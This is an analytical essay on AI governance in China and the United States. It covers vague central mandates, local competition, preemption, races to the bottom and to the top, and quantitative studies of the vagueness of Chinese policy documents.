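# Vague central mandates and competitive local implementation in technology governance

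## How China and the United States divide power over technology

National governments often announce goals for a new technology without saying what anyone must do. Provinces, cities or states then supply the detail, competing with one another because their officials want companies, money or influence for their own area. China and the United States, the two leading countries in artificial intelligence (AI), each have a version of this pattern. China's leaders have issued broad plans for AI since 2017, and local governments have responded with subsidies, research parks and rules that differ from place to place. In the United States, Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the states have written their own. As a result, a person in one province or state may get less protection from a dangerous or badly made AI system than a person in another.

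### Vague, unenforced or absent

A vague mandate is an instruction or standard from the central government that sets a goal without specifying what it requires, allows or forbids. For example, China's 2022 regulation on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses which posts, videos and products people see online, requires platforms to "actively transmit positive energy". Researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, count this among many provisions in China's early AI rules that were too vague to enforce. A platform might obey by promoting cheerful videos, by burying gloomy ones or by changing almost nothing, and inspectors in two cities could reach opposite verdicts on the same app. Other parts of the regulation were more definite. It gave users some control over personalisation, and platforms responded by adding a way to switch recommendations off.

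Poor enforcement is a separate problem from vagueness, though the two can look alike because both let conduct vary from place to place. In 2011 China's State Council, the national cabinet, capped the country's annual water use at 670 billion cubic metres, divided the total into quotas and made compliance part of officials' evaluations. A city that exceeds its quota breaks a clear rule. As a rough test, a rule is clear if two honest officials reading it would agree that a company had broken it. More inspectors or heavier penalties may help when companies break a clear rule, but extra inspectors cannot settle what a vague one means.

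A vague mandate gives local governments an instruction to interpret, whereas without any central rule they act on whatever authority they already hold. Such a mandate may also become fairly precise within a year or two. After Chinese regulators issued general measures on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content) in 2023, standards bodies wrote detailed technical documents that gave developers a clearer way to comply.

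### The Chinese chain of command

When President Trump signed an executive order on AI in December 2025, he said, "China is unified because they have one vote, that's President Xi," according to LAist. He had a point about formal authority, since China is a unitary state and the central government can take back any power its provinces hold. But Beijing's decisions pass through several layers of officials before cities carry them out, and those officials have their own budgets and ambitions.

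The leaders of the Communist Party and the State Council issue laws, plans, opinions and notices. These pass down to the Party committee and government at each lower level, which can call on all their departments to carry them out. Ministries add more specific rules, and their priorities differ. In the Carnegie Endowment's account, the Ministry of Science and Technology led the work on the 2017 AI plan, when the aim was growth and regulation was minimal. From 2020 the dominant authority was the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which concentrated on controlling content. After the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, the National Development and Reform Commission, which plans the economy, gained influence. It signed the 2023 measures on generative AI second, ahead of five other agencies, and in China the order of signatures affects budgets and careers.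 The central government thus contains rival agencies, and one may press a city for growth while another presses it for control.

Provincial and local governments pay for most of China's public spending on science and technology. Nesta, a British innovation foundation, puts their share at 48 per cent in 2007–2011 and 59 per cent in 2015–2016. Those figures are a decade old and cover all of science and technology, but this spending is why Beijing depends on local governments to turn a plan into laboratories and companies. Local governments also have wide freedom in how they carry out national plans. By the end of 2018 more than 20 provinces had issued at least 30 policies to support AI. The cities of Hangzhou and Hefei had AI policies before the central government did.

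The political scientists Heilmann and Perry, in *Embracing Uncertainty*, trace this arrangement to the Communist Party's years as a guerrilla movement. Leaders of its scattered wartime bases had to improvise under central political authority, and Mao's successors applied the same habit to economic growth. Heilmann and Perry think this habit helps explain why the Chinese system has adapted so well to shocks. As a drawback, they note that the lack of political restraints on those in power contributes to corruption, weak consumer protection and environmental damage, and the last two are the kind of failure that safety rules exist to prevent.

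Control over careers holds the system together. Under the *nomenklatura* system, which China adopted from the Soviet Union, the Party decides who fills important posts, and officials depend on the level above them for promotion. Heilmann and Perry cite the China scholars Barry Naughton and Dali Yang, who call *nomenklatura* the most important institution reinforcing national unity. A mayor who wants a provincial post has to impress the provincial leadership, and local voters have little say.

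When the centre sets a number, as it did for water, superiors can check whether a mayor has met it, but when it sets only a direction, the mayor has to guess what they will reward. The safest guess is visible results, such as a new park, a company that moves its headquarters to the city, or a higher growth rate. A safety inspection that prevents an accident leaves much less to show, so the incentive favours promoting a technology unless the centre also grades officials on safety. This is an inference from how appointments work, and it does not prove that any particular mayor neglected safety. Officials who fear blame for a public scandal also have a reason to be careful.

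Beijing can also withdraw the freedom that its broad mandates allow. Starting in 2020, it suspended the finance company Ant Group's stock market listing at the last minute, fined the online retailer Alibaba $2.8 billion and nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry. No province could have sued to stop this. China's leaders have kept similar flexibility in AI legislation. While trying to catch up with American AI after 2022, they delayed plans for a comprehensive AI law and adjusted existing rules step by step.

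### The American division of powers

American states can legislate without instruction from the federal government. They have a general power, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of their residents. The federal government has no such general power, but when Congress legislates within its powers, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail over conflicting state law. This is called preemption.

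*Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, describes two ways Congress can preempt state law. It can do so explicitly, through a clause in a statute, or by implication, through the statute's structure and purpose. Courts find implied preemption when nobody could obey both laws at once, when a state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve, or when federal regulation fills a whole field, as it does for nuclear safety. In every case, judges look for Congress's purpose. They sometimes start by presuming that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, though the Supreme Court has applied that presumption unevenly. So a vague federal statute on AI would leave judges to decide how many state laws survived it.

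A federal rule can be a safety floor, a central minimum that local governments may exceed but not undercut. It can also be a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more. Congress can protect stricter state laws with a savings clause, but a statute's wording does not always settle whether those laws survive. In a car safety case in 2000, the Supreme Court held that federal regulation blocked claims under state law even though the statute's preemption clause did not expressly cover them. A state may therefore not know whether a federal rule is a floor or a ceiling until a court decides.

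The general arguments over preemption are old. Supporters want one set of rules for a national market and prefer to rely on federal agencies' expertise. Opponents want states to be able to experiment, see state politicians as more closely accountable, and point out that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect.

The Constitution can also block a state law where Congress has passed nothing, because it limits how far states may burden commerce between states. Bullock (2025) argues in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, that this limit is narrower than many critics of state AI laws suggest. He reads a 2023 Supreme Court decision as protecting most state laws that do not deliberately favour local businesses over outsiders. A state that burdened outside AI developers while exempting its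 own would probably lose in court.

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal officials, and it cannot by itself void a state law. Bullock and the law firm Steptoe agree on this. A president can order officials to sue states or to look for grants they can withhold, and that pressure may persuade some legislatures to back down, but a state's law stays in force until a court strikes it down or the legislature repeals it.

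### Why the two cases are not alike

China's central authorities issue binding but broad directives, while the United States has no general AI statute. The closest it has to a national standard is a phrase in Trump's December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in the Federal Register, which calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The order does not define the phrase, and its wording implies that the standard does not yet exist. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported in September that members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills.

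States have gone ahead with their own AI laws. Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, counts more than 1,200 state AI bills in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI in spite of it, according to ABC News in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). By December 2026, nearly every state with a legislative session that year had seen AI bills, according to CCIA (2026), a trade association of computer and communications companies.

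A Chinese city that builds an AI park is carrying out a national instruction, however loosely worded, while an American state legislature that passes an AI law is using its own authority, sometimes against the president's wishes. This limits what a comparison can prove. Any divergence among American state AI laws is mainly evidence of what happens when the central government has not legislated. A vague federal statute, interpreted by courts and enforced by agencies, might have quite different effects. Evidence from China bears more directly on vague mandates, but there the central government appoints the people who interpret them.

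### Competing for investment and competing to write the rules

Local governments compete over two things, which may affect safety differently. One is investment. The Carnegie Endowment describes Chinese provinces and cities that built research parks and offered generous subsidies to companies and skilled people, each hoping to become a national AI hub. American states also use tax breaks to attract data centres. A government that wants a company to move in has a reason to keep its rules light or apply them gently.

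Local governments also compete to lead in making rules. Analysts at Brookings, a Washington think tank, describe California as the test bed for governing frontier models. These are the most capable AI models, which state laws identify by the amount of computation used to train them. New York followed with a law that at first differed from California's in its definitions, obligations and penalties, then amended it to match California's closely. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, calls this change an example of the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. In July 2026 Illinois went further and required independent audits of developers' safety practices, which no other American state does. Chinese local governments can seek the same kind of influence through a policy pilot, a trial in selected places before a decision on national use. A government that wants others to copy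 its rules has a reason to write rules that work and that companies can accept, and such rules may be strict or mild.

### Three senses of consistency

Safety requirements can be more or less consistent across places in their text, their enforcement and the protection they give.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California generally gives developers of frontier models 15 days to report serious safety incidents, while New York gives them less time. The two laws have similar scope, so a company that meets New York's deadline will normally meet California's.

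Enforcement depends on which agency is responsible. According to the accounting firm KPMG, California's incident reports go to its emergency services office and New York's to its financial regulator, while Illinois has put its emergency management agency in charge of its law. Even if the three laws were worded identically, one agency might investigate every report while another only kept them on file.

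Dunne expects many developers of frontier models to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers live, much as global companies applied the European Union's data protection law worldwide rather than run separate systems. If he is right, residents of a state with no AI law would get much of the protection that Californians have. This forecast rests on an analogy, and it still has to be tested against what developers do in states without such laws.

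None of these senses concerns how strict the rules are. CCIA complains that companies working across state lines face varying definitions, obligations and enforcement standards. That may well be a fair complaint about the burden on companies, but a uniform rule that required very little could resolve it. Bullock argues that Trump's order aims mainly to remove unwanted state laws and only secondarily to create federal policy. If Congress voided the states' AI laws without replacing them, the fifty states would be uniform, but their residents would have no protection from AI safety rules. A federal safety minimum would allow more variation in the law, since California could exceed it while other states only met it, but no state could offer its residents less protection.

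## What theory predicts when the centre is vague and localities compete

China's leaders can dismiss any governor, so they could write precise orders and punish whoever ignored them, but they often leave the details open. Scholars disagree about how far this is a skilful way to run a large country and how far a way to avoid responsibility. They also disagree about whether competition between local governments weakens safety rules or improves them.

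### Why leaders leave orders vague

One reason for central leaders to keep mandates vague is that conditions differ from place to place and they cannot foresee what will work. In the guerrilla tradition that Heilmann and Perry describe, leaders trust pilot efforts more than abstract theory and avoid binding commitments so they can change course quickly. This approach makes most sense for new technologies, which engineers in Shenzhen may understand better than a ministry in Beijing.

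Vagueness also keeps subordinates attentive. Zhan and Qin (2017), in *The art of political ambiguity*, studied a national campaign to rebuild the countryside. They argue that higher authorities in China often issue ambivalent orders on purpose and withhold information about their aims, so that lower officials must keep guessing what their superiors want. Officials who do not know how much their superiors expect have a reason to do more than the neighbouring city. Kim (2022), in *At Your Own Risk*, notes that Chinese leaders have often left the limits of local officials' discretion unclear, contrary to standard economic models of delegation.

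Leaders may also disagree among themselves. *Intentional Ambiguity in Chinese Policymaking* (Gohli and Fischer, 2019) explains that two sides in diplomacy can avoid a confrontation by discussing a sensitive subject imprecisely. Beijing's rival agencies can do the same by signing a document that promises development and safety without ranking them. The disagreement then passes to the cities, where a mayor who must meet growth targets has to settle it.

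The least flattering reason for keeping mandates vague is to avoid blame. Zhan and Qin list reduced accountability for failure among the purposes of ambiguity, and Heilmann and Perry say that the unclear division of labour lightens central leaders' accountability while leaving localities to fend for themselves. Gohli and Fischer found an example in China's plans for smart grids, electricity networks that use digital data to balance supply and demand. They conducted 18 interviews in 2018 with grid employees, academics, managers and others. The government had set no indicators or deadlines for measuring progress, and one interviewee observed that the programme would therefore always succeed. An employee of the state grid company had suggested that smart grids would end blackouts, but when he argued with a resident over dinner about a recent one, he said they would only make blackouts shorter.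 Safety rules with goals this loose would be hard to correct, because no accident would count as proof that they had failed.

### Room to improvise, and lines officials may not cross

The political scientist Yuen Yuen Ang makes the most developed case for vagueness. She calls the Chinese system "directed improvisation". According to LSE (2017), a review of her book on a London School of Economics blog, the state sets broad and often very vague parameters and officials improvise within them, sometimes with results that astonish Beijing. SMU's *Recap* of a lecture she gave at the Texas university describes central authorities as directing and local ones as finding local solutions to local problems.

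Ang argues that grey directives work only alongside clear ones. A grey directive is a central document that neither clearly permits nor clearly forbids something, or that invites local experiment. It has to be combined with orders that endorse practices that have worked and orders that forbid something outright. If leaders always gave vague instructions and set no limits, she says, the result would be confusion. In her later counts of central directives, clear ones outnumbered vague ones.

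Rural industry followed this sequence. In 1979 the State Council issued guidelines that neither endorsed nor banned small collective enterprises in the countryside, and urged local governments to explore what suited local conditions. Some cautiously did, and the enterprises' success surprised Deng Xiaoping and the rest of the leadership. In 1984 the State Council explicitly endorsed them, and their number then rose sharply across the country.

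Gohli and Fischer heard something similar about electricity from grid employees in Tianjin, who said that local policies specified what they could not do but left open how to reach the objectives. The prohibitions matter most for safety, because an order to develop an industry gives competing cities no reason to stop at any particular risk. But leaders can only forbid dangers they have recognised, and they may be slow to recognise those of a new technology.

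### What Chinese competition rewards

Chenggang Xu (2011), in *The Fundamental Institutions of China's Reforms and Development*, attributes the intense competition among Chinese local governments to a system he calls "regionally decentralized authoritarianism". The centre controls appointments, so officials compete for promotion, while provinces, cities and counties run most of the economy. Each province is relatively self-contained, so it can lay off workers at a state factory and arrange their unemployment benefits itself, and if the reform fails, the damage mostly stays within the province. Soviet planners, by contrast, worked through specialised ministries, so even a small trial needed coordination from Moscow.

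Xu's best example is farming. In the late 1970s a few local officials in Anhui, Sichuan and Guangdong contracted land out to individual households, although national policy forbade it. Deng stayed quiet until the results were clearly good. Farm output rose by more than 61 per cent between 1978 and 1984, and one study credited the reform with 78 per cent of the gain in productivity. The case gives only limited support to vague mandates, because the officials were defying a clear ban that leaders chose not to enforce.

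Xu argues that the competition works only when a single indicator, such as economic growth, can sum up what officials are supposed to achieve. When they have several tasks, they pursue those that superiors can measure and neglect the others. They may even compete through policies that benefit their own region and damage its neighbours.

Local governments may ignore even a clear numerical target. From 2001 the central government gave each province a yearly quota for converting farmland to other uses. Local governments ignored the quotas because they could pay farmers roughly what their crops were worth and sell the land to developers for far more. Xu concludes that the centre can safely delegate regulation only if local governments control what they regulate and have a strong interest in regulating it, and if the centre controls what it rations. The rationing of stock market listings in the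 1990s came close to meeting these conditions, and provinces that disclosed better information about their companies later received larger quotas. Pollution quotas did not work well, because local governments controlled both the emissions and the data. Accidents with a new technology look more like pollution, since the company and the city usually learn of them first.

### When harm crosses the border

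In a race to the bottom, local governments weaken their rules to attract business from one another. Spillovers, the harms or benefits of one place's rules for people elsewhere, make such a race more damaging and can cause the same result even if no company moves.

Suppose two provinces each choose between a strict and a lax safety rule. If both are strict, each scores 0. A lax rule saves a province's firms 3 and causes harm of 4, split equally between the two provinces. The table shows one province's score for each combination of rules.

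| | Other province strict | Other province lax |
|---|---|---|
| **This province strict** | 0 | −2 |
| **This province lax** | +1 | −1 |

A province gains 1 by being lax whatever its neighbour does, because it keeps the whole saving of 3 and suffers only 2 of the harm. Both provinces therefore choose the lax rule and end at −1 instead of 0. If lax rules also drew firms across the border, the incentive to be lax would be stronger.

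A safety floor that ruled out the lax option would bring both provinces back to 0. A vague mandate to develop the industry safely would not, because each province could describe its lax rule as safe enough.

Now suppose that nine tenths of the harm falls within the province that causes it. The lax rule still saves 3 and does harm of 4, but a province that adopts it suffers 3.6 of that harm and loses 0.6 overall. Each province therefore prefers the strict rule even without a central order. With these numbers, this is true whenever more than three quarters of the harm falls within the province.

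This assumes that officials weigh harm to residents as heavily as savings to firms. Xu's argument about unmeasured tasks gives a reason to doubt it. Even when nine tenths of the harm falls within the locality, an official would choose the lax rule if superiors noticed less than five sixths of that harm.

Strict rules can also be a mistake. If the lax rule saved firms 5 instead of 3, two lax provinces would each end at +1, and a strict floor would make both worse off. This possibility is central to the case for leaving regulation to the states. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that states regulate efficiently because they compete for mobile economic resources, though it acknowledges that effects across state borders are a reason for national rules. The legal scholar Peter Swire, writing about the environment, defends the race-to-the-bottom theory against its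 critics. He argues that competition among states would produce significant failures if the federal government repealed its minimum standards.

### Why strict rules sometimes spread

Historical evidence for a race to attract firms is thinner than public debate suggests. Such a race requires firms to move in response to differences in regulation, and governments to set their rules to influence those moves. Carruthers and Lamoreaux (2016), in *Regulatory Races*, surveyed research on labour, the environment, corporate governance, and banking and finance, and found that both conditions hold only in rare circumstances. This is a serious objection to the idea that strict states will lose their industry, but it does not undermine the two-province example, because the provinces there reach a bad outcome even when no firm moves.

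In some cases strict rules spread. The political scientist David Vogel called this the "California effect" because other states tightened their car emission standards to match California's. Companies that want to sell in a large, strict market have to meet its standard, and may find it cheaper to make one version of a product than several. Once they have paid for the stricter version, they have less reason to oppose the same rule elsewhere. In the example, neither province would gain from a lax rule if it saved firms less than 2.

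Vogel and Kagan, in *Dynamics of Regulatory Change*, limit the claim to "certain circumstances", and the type of rule is probably the most important of them. An exhaust standard applies to every car sold in a market, wherever it was built, while a limit on working hours applies only to factories within the jurisdiction. The legal scholar Anu Bradford (2014) makes a stronger claim, arguing that market forces alone are enough to turn European Union standards into global ones, which she calls the "Brussels Effect". Dunne's forecast that AI developers will follow the strictest common standard everywhere relies on similar reasoning. That reasoning would not hold for rules on where a data centre may draw its cooling water, because they protect only the people nearby.

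States may also end up somewhere in between. In *The Race to the Middle*, the legal scholar William Magnuson argues that they tend to adopt mediocre but satisfactory rules. Copying an established law saves a legislature from having to find out what works, companies prefer rules they already know, and compatible rules become more useful as more states adopt them. A mainstream law is also less likely to provoke federal intervention. New York's decision to amend its AI law to match California's fits this account. If Magnuson is right, rules may become consistent without a central order, but they may also converge on a weak requirement because it was the first one available.

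### When nobody knows the right rule

The classic argument for letting states differ comes from the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who wrote in 1932 that a state could serve as a laboratory for new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". The argument is stronger when people know less at the start.

Suppose four provinces face four candidate rules for a new technology. Only one works, nobody knows which, and a year's trial shows whether a rule works. If the national government tries one rule at a time in all four provinces, it spends zero, one, two or three years on wrong rules. That adds up to 0, 4, 8 or 12 province-years under a wrong rule, an average of 6. If each province tries a different rule, three of them spend one year under a wrong rule and then switch to the one that worked, for a total of 3 province-years. The national government does better only if its first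 guess is right, which happens one time in four.

Both calculations assume that harm stays in the province that caused it. If a wrong rule in one province could injure people in the other three, the trial would expose everyone to three wrong rules at once. The case for experimenting is therefore weakest for risks that cross borders.

The example shows the value of trying different rules at the same time, which is possible without a vague mandate. Cai and Treisman (2007), in *Political decentralization and policy experimentation*, point out that central governments can vary policy by region, and often do. Leonid Brezhnev authorised regional economic experiments in the Soviet Union, and a 2003 survey counted well over 100 pilot schemes that the British government had run in five years. Beijing could assign one candidate rule to each province.

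Provinces left to choose for themselves might do worse. Cai and Treisman show that local governments tend to choose the same, most promising experiment, which in the example would bring the average back to 6 province-years under a rule that does not work. Provinces may also wait for another to take the risk. If three kept an old rule that did not work while the fourth tried the candidates in turn, the total would be 3, 7, 11 or 12 province-years, depending on which candidate was right, and 8.25 on average. Cai and Treisman's formal model compares local with national elections and finds that decentralised governments usually experiment too little and central ones too much. One reason is that a national candidate needs to win only some districts and can gamble with the others. This reason does not apply to China, where leaders do not face such elections.

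In the model in Callander and Harstad's (2013) *Experimentation in Federal Systems*, districts deliberately choose policies their neighbours will not like, to stop them from copying for free, even if this leaves the districts themselves somewhat worse off. Differences between local rules may then have little to do with local needs and teach other places very little. Their remedy is to let districts experiment first and have the central government impose one policy afterwards. Each district then has a reason to develop a policy good enough to be chosen, although the loser may have to live with one that suits it less well. Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2015) gives the Massachusetts health reform under Governor Mitt Romney as an example of a state approach that national policy later took up.

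Vague orders still have one clear advantage over assigned trials, which is that central officials do not need to know the candidate policies in advance. The four-province example starts with a list of candidates, but central officials may not have one. Xu says that most ideas in the first thirty years of Chinese reform came from outside the central government, and that officials who merely carry out someone else's experiment have little reason to notice and solve problems. A ministry in Beijing could not have assigned household farming as a trial in 1978, because its own leaders had banned it.

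### Whether anyone reads the results honestly

The gain in the second example disappears if officials misreport. If all four provinces call their rule a success, each keeps it, and three of them stay under a wrong rule. By the end of the second year, this adds up to 6 province-years under a wrong rule, and the total rises by 3 every year after that. A national government that declared its first guess a success would do no better on average, since three times out of four it would leave all four provinces under a wrong rule.

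During the Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign from 1958 to raise grain and steel output, provincial leaders competed to please him by exaggerating their harvests. They then seized food from peasants to meet the higher delivery quotas that resulted. In *The Totalitarian Gene*, a review of Xu's 2025 book, Pei (2026) calls this the main cause of a famine that killed more than 30 million people. Xu's book renamed the Chinese system "regionally administered totalitarianism", partly because the Party has kept control of appointments, property and the courts. The same competition later produced fast growth, when Deng's government rewarded officials for investment and new infrastructure, which are much harder to fake than grain figures.

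A safety record is easier to falsify than a road, because a city can improve it by not recording accidents. *Institutional Ambiguity Enables Successful Centralization* (2025), a study of China and Vietnam, reports that local officials sometimes compel the bureaucrats who collect information to manipulate it before it reaches national leaders. Research summarised by FPRI (2024), an American foreign policy institute, found that Chinese superiors often decided promotions without accurate information. Officials may also place policy pilots where they are most likely to succeed, a bias that economists have documented in China.

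American states have a free press, courts and elections to expose false claims, but they seldom design their laws as experiments. In *Federal Laboratories of Democracy*, Wiseman and Owen argue that the myth of states as laboratories has survived even as more people recognise that states avoid risk and free-ride on one another. They rank experiments by rigour, which includes controlling for other causes. If accidents fell after a state passed a strict AI law, its legislators could claim success even if better technology had reduced accidents everywhere.

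### Prestige and voters' trust

Both examples leave out motives that might make local governments more careful. Local governments compete for more than firms. In competition law, *Antitrust and Regulatory Federalism* (Fox, 2000) found only a modest race to the bottom, alongside a race to the top and a race to be the model for the world. Politicians also want voters to trust them, and a fatal accident can end their careers.

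Prestige alone could change the outcome in the two-province example. Each province gains only 1 by being lax, so officials who expected credit worth more than 1 for a strict rule would adopt it, and neither province would suffer. But if superiors or the press give the most credit to the city that deploys a technology first, prestige strengthens the case for the lax rule.

Voters' trust is a limited remedy for spillover. Well-informed voters would punish a governor who hid harm done at home, which helps where most of the harm stays there. But when half of it falls on the neighbours, even a governor who served the voters faithfully would choose the lax rule, since it saves the state 3 and costs it 2, while the other 2 falls on people who vote elsewhere. Voters in both states would gain from a minimum standard that bound them both, so a governor can truthfully tell them that a national minimum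 is in their interest while keeping the state's own rule lax until one exists.

In the four-province trial, ambition makes officials more willing to experiment, because a province whose rule is adopted nationally gains influence. It also tempts them to exaggerate their results. Fear of failure discourages experiment, since three of the four provinces are certain to pick a wrong rule, and an official whose career would suffer may refuse to take part. Gohli and Fischer's interviewees described this effect in China under Xi Jinping's anti-corruption campaign. Local officials who might once have used the freedom a vague order gave them preferred to send proposals to their superiors and wait for approval.

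## Studies that measure vagueness in policy documents

Much of the theory about vague mandates rests on a few famous documents and the impressions of scholars who have read Chinese policy for decades. In five recent studies, researchers instead classified hundreds or thousands of documents by their wording or contents. Their results can be used to check how often Chinese leaders leave requirements open, on which subjects, and what provinces write in response. All five studies cover only China, so they can't be used to compare Beijing's wording with that of American federal law.

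### Grey, black and red directives

Ang (2023), in *Ambiguity and Clarity in China's Adaptive Policy Communication*, tested the long-held scholarly view that the higher levels of the Chinese state usually give vague orders. She analyzed 4,923 directives that the State Council and the General Office of the Party's Central Committee issued from 1978 to 2017, after excluding 217 that were unsuitable for analysis, such as notices of one or two lines.

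Ang closely read more than 190 directives and drew up a list of 184 keywords, each indicating one of three categories. Besides grey, the ambiguous or experimental kind already described, she used black for directives that clearly state what officials can or should do, and red for those that clearly state what they cannot do. A program scored each directive by counting its keywords and adjusting for length. A clustering algorithm, which groups similar items, then set the minimum score for each category. Directives with few or no keywords formed a fourth, neutral group.

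One grey example is the State Council's approval of an experimental zone for cross-border online trade in Hangzhou. It contains phrases such as "relevant organs", "gradually", "explore" and "adjust according to the times", along with a few black keywords and no red ones. Officials in the province could tell Beijing wanted the zone but had to work out much of the rest themselves.

Of the 4,923 directives, 23 per cent were grey (vague), 20 per cent black, 14 per cent red and 43 per cent neutral. Ang concludes that Beijing is clear more often than it is vague, since black and red together make up 34 per cent. The old impression of vagueness was exaggerated, but vague directives are still common, at about 40 per cent of those that were not neutral.

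Grey directives were most common in new industries, which include e-commerce, ride-hailing, big data and AI. There they made up 59 per cent of directives, by far the highest share in any of Ang's 22 policy domains, while only 9 per cent were red. Red directives were most common in public security (28 per cent), followed by finance (27 per cent) and land (24 per cent). Ang argues that leaders allow flexibility where a subject is new and uncertain, and set firm limits on matters of political stability, national security and shared resources such as farmland.

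Vagueness also varies with the type of document. Among laws and regulations, 5 per cent were grey and 28 per cent were red, compared with 37 per cent and 8 per cent among documents called "suggestions". Policy on a technology will therefore look vaguer if Beijing governs it through plans and suggestions rather than regulations, even if the leaders are equally sure of what they want.

Ang's neutral group may include many clear rules. About 60 per cent of laws and regulations were neutral, and another 7 per cent were black. She interprets neutral directives as mainly logistical, such as notices about meetings or new committees, but few laws fit that description. Many neutral laws probably set precise requirements in technical language that the 184 keywords miss, in which case her figures understate how often Beijing is clear. Keywords can also make a clear rule look vague. A strict ban that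 "relevant organs" must enforce contains a grey phrase, although it is vague only about who enforces it.

### From Deng to Xi

Deng Xiaoping described reform as crossing the river by touching the stones, but only 14 per cent of the directives from his period were grey (vague). Another 26 per cent were black and 15 per cent were red. Three of the most common keywords were "approve", "can" and "must not". Ang suggests that officials who had just lived through the political attacks of the Cultural Revolution needed explicit permission before they would embrace market reforms.

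Red directives peaked under Jiang Zemin, whose government was building a modern regulatory system. They made up 56 per cent of directives on land and 37 per cent of those on banking and securities. Grey directives became more common under Hu Jintao, reaching 53 per cent in industrial management, while public security stayed comparatively clear. The grey share peaked in 2015 under Xi Jinping, which is surprising for a leader known for concentrating power. It rose in both Party and State Council documents, and the share of directives mentioning experiments and pilots also peaked under Xi.

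The directives on new industries changed most. Under Jiang all of them were red, because regulators saw the internet mainly as something to censor. In Xi's first five years 71 per cent were grey and none were red. Late in 2020 the central government began cracking down on the large technology companies. Directives on a subject can thus go from clear to vague and back within about twenty years, depending on what leaders think the danger is.

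Ang warns against reading too much into the comparison. Her data stop in 2017, the year of China's national AI plan, and cover only Xi's first term. Some of the shares are probably based on only a few documents, since every directive on family planning and on the military under Xi was grey. Grey orders also don't necessarily lead to experiments. Ang, like Gohli and Fischer's interviewees, thinks Xi's anti-corruption campaign made officials reluctant to act.

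### Clear aims with open methods

Ang's grey category covers both leaders who have not decided what they want and leaders who have decided but want local officials to find the method. A later team that included Ang separated the two. In *Creation of the Chinese Adaptive Policy Communication Corpus*, Sun, Chang and colleagues (2025) collected 337,056 national laws, administrative regulations and ministerial rules issued between October 1949 and March 2023. Because one document may forbid one thing and leave another open, they divided the documents into about 3.3 million paragraphs and sorted the paragraphs into five categories.

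| Category | Message to officials | Typical content |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibiting (red) | No | A ban on diverting subsidy money |
| Ambiguous (grey) | Perhaps | "Relevant departments" may weigh the matter and decide |
| Flexible (charcoal) | Yes, in your own way | Promote a technology through trials suited to local conditions |
| Authorising (black) | Yes, you can | Support for private business |
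| Pressuring (yellow) | Yes, you must | A target that counts towards officials' performance ratings |

The coders had to judge whether a paragraph's intent was clear, regardless of how much detail it contained. A paragraph telling cities to promote self-driving cars as they see fit would therefore count as flexible, not ambiguous. It would still be a vague mandate, because it sets a goal without specifying what cities must require of the cars.

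Three trained coders labelled 6,000 paragraphs by hand. During training, their agreement rose from 0.67 to 0.86, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model fine-tuned on their labels sorted the remaining paragraphs. It was weakest at spotting prohibitions, scoring 0.68 out of 1, against 0.91 for instructions to act. When it divided those instructions among the other four categories, it matched the experts on 87.5 per cent of test paragraphs. The published version, *CAPC-CG* (Sun, Chang and colleagues, 2026), corrected the number of documents to 337,038 and reported that most errors in this last step confused flexible with ambiguous paragraphs. In that step, the model is thus least reliable at distinguishing undecided leaders from leaders who want experiments.

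Flexible wording scored 0.91 in both digital transformation and science and technology innovation, and the researchers describe it as dominant almost exclusively in technology fields like these. This fits Ang's result for new industries and refines it by suggesting that Beijing usually knows it wants a technology but leaves the method to others.

The two studies agree less about change over time. Sun and colleagues found that prohibitions remained a small share compared with authorisations, especially after Deng's reforms began, and that major events such as economic shifts and public health crises influenced the pattern more than changes of leader did. Ang, however, found marked differences between leaders. This may be partly because the studies cover different documents. About 96 per cent of the larger corpus consists of ministerial rules, which Ang did not include, and ministries may react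 to events while the top leadership's documents reflect its own priorities. The disagreement is only partial, since the 2026 version also reports that pressuring and flexible wording became more prominent under Xi.

The Chinese government has withheld some documents, particularly those from the Cultural Revolution, so the corpus includes only published ones. It also ends a few months before the 2023 measures on generative AI.

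### How China's AI policy changed

*Dual-Axis Policy Entailment* (Chang, Ang and Sun, 2026) examines what happens to a policy after its first document by comparing pairs of earlier and later paragraphs. Experts labelled 1,000 pairs from many policy fields for whether the two paragraphs concerned the same policy and, if so, whether the later one continued, expanded, restricted or reversed it. The researchers trained a model on these labels and applied it to about 66,000 pairs on AI from national, ministerial and provincial documents. The table gives the model's results for the last two leaders.

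| Later paragraph compared with the earlier one | Hu era, 2003–2012 | Xi era, 2013–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Continues the policy | 128 | 3,109 |
| Expands it | 36 | 1,147 |
| Restricts it | 10 | 86 |
| Reverses it | 0 | 18 |
| Concerns a different policy | 542 | 60,951 |

Chang and colleagues take these numbers as evidence against the common Western view that China has steadily tightened its AI policy. The numbers cannot settle whether it has, because "expansion" covers wider reach and more money but also more obligations and stricter requirements. One labelled example of an expansion is the water ministry's staffing standards, which followed general guidance on village water supply. A new duty to test AI systems for safety would also count, so the 1,147 expansions may include both subsidies and strict rules.

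If governments had often loosened written AI rules to attract companies in a race to the bottom, the changes should appear as reversals or as restrictions, a category that includes relaxed obligations. Under Xi, 104 pairs fell into these two categories, about 2 per cent of the pairs that concerned the same policy, and some of those may have cut back a subsidy programme without changing any rules. Explicit loosening therefore seems to have been rare, but a city can also attract companies by never writing a rule or by ignoring the one it has.

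These categories are also hard to apply. In the 20 cases where two experts both judged that a policy had continued, expanded or contracted, they chose the same category in only 7. The model's labels matched the experts' about as closely as the experts' labels matched each other, so the model is a fair substitute for a human reader, though its labels are imprecise.

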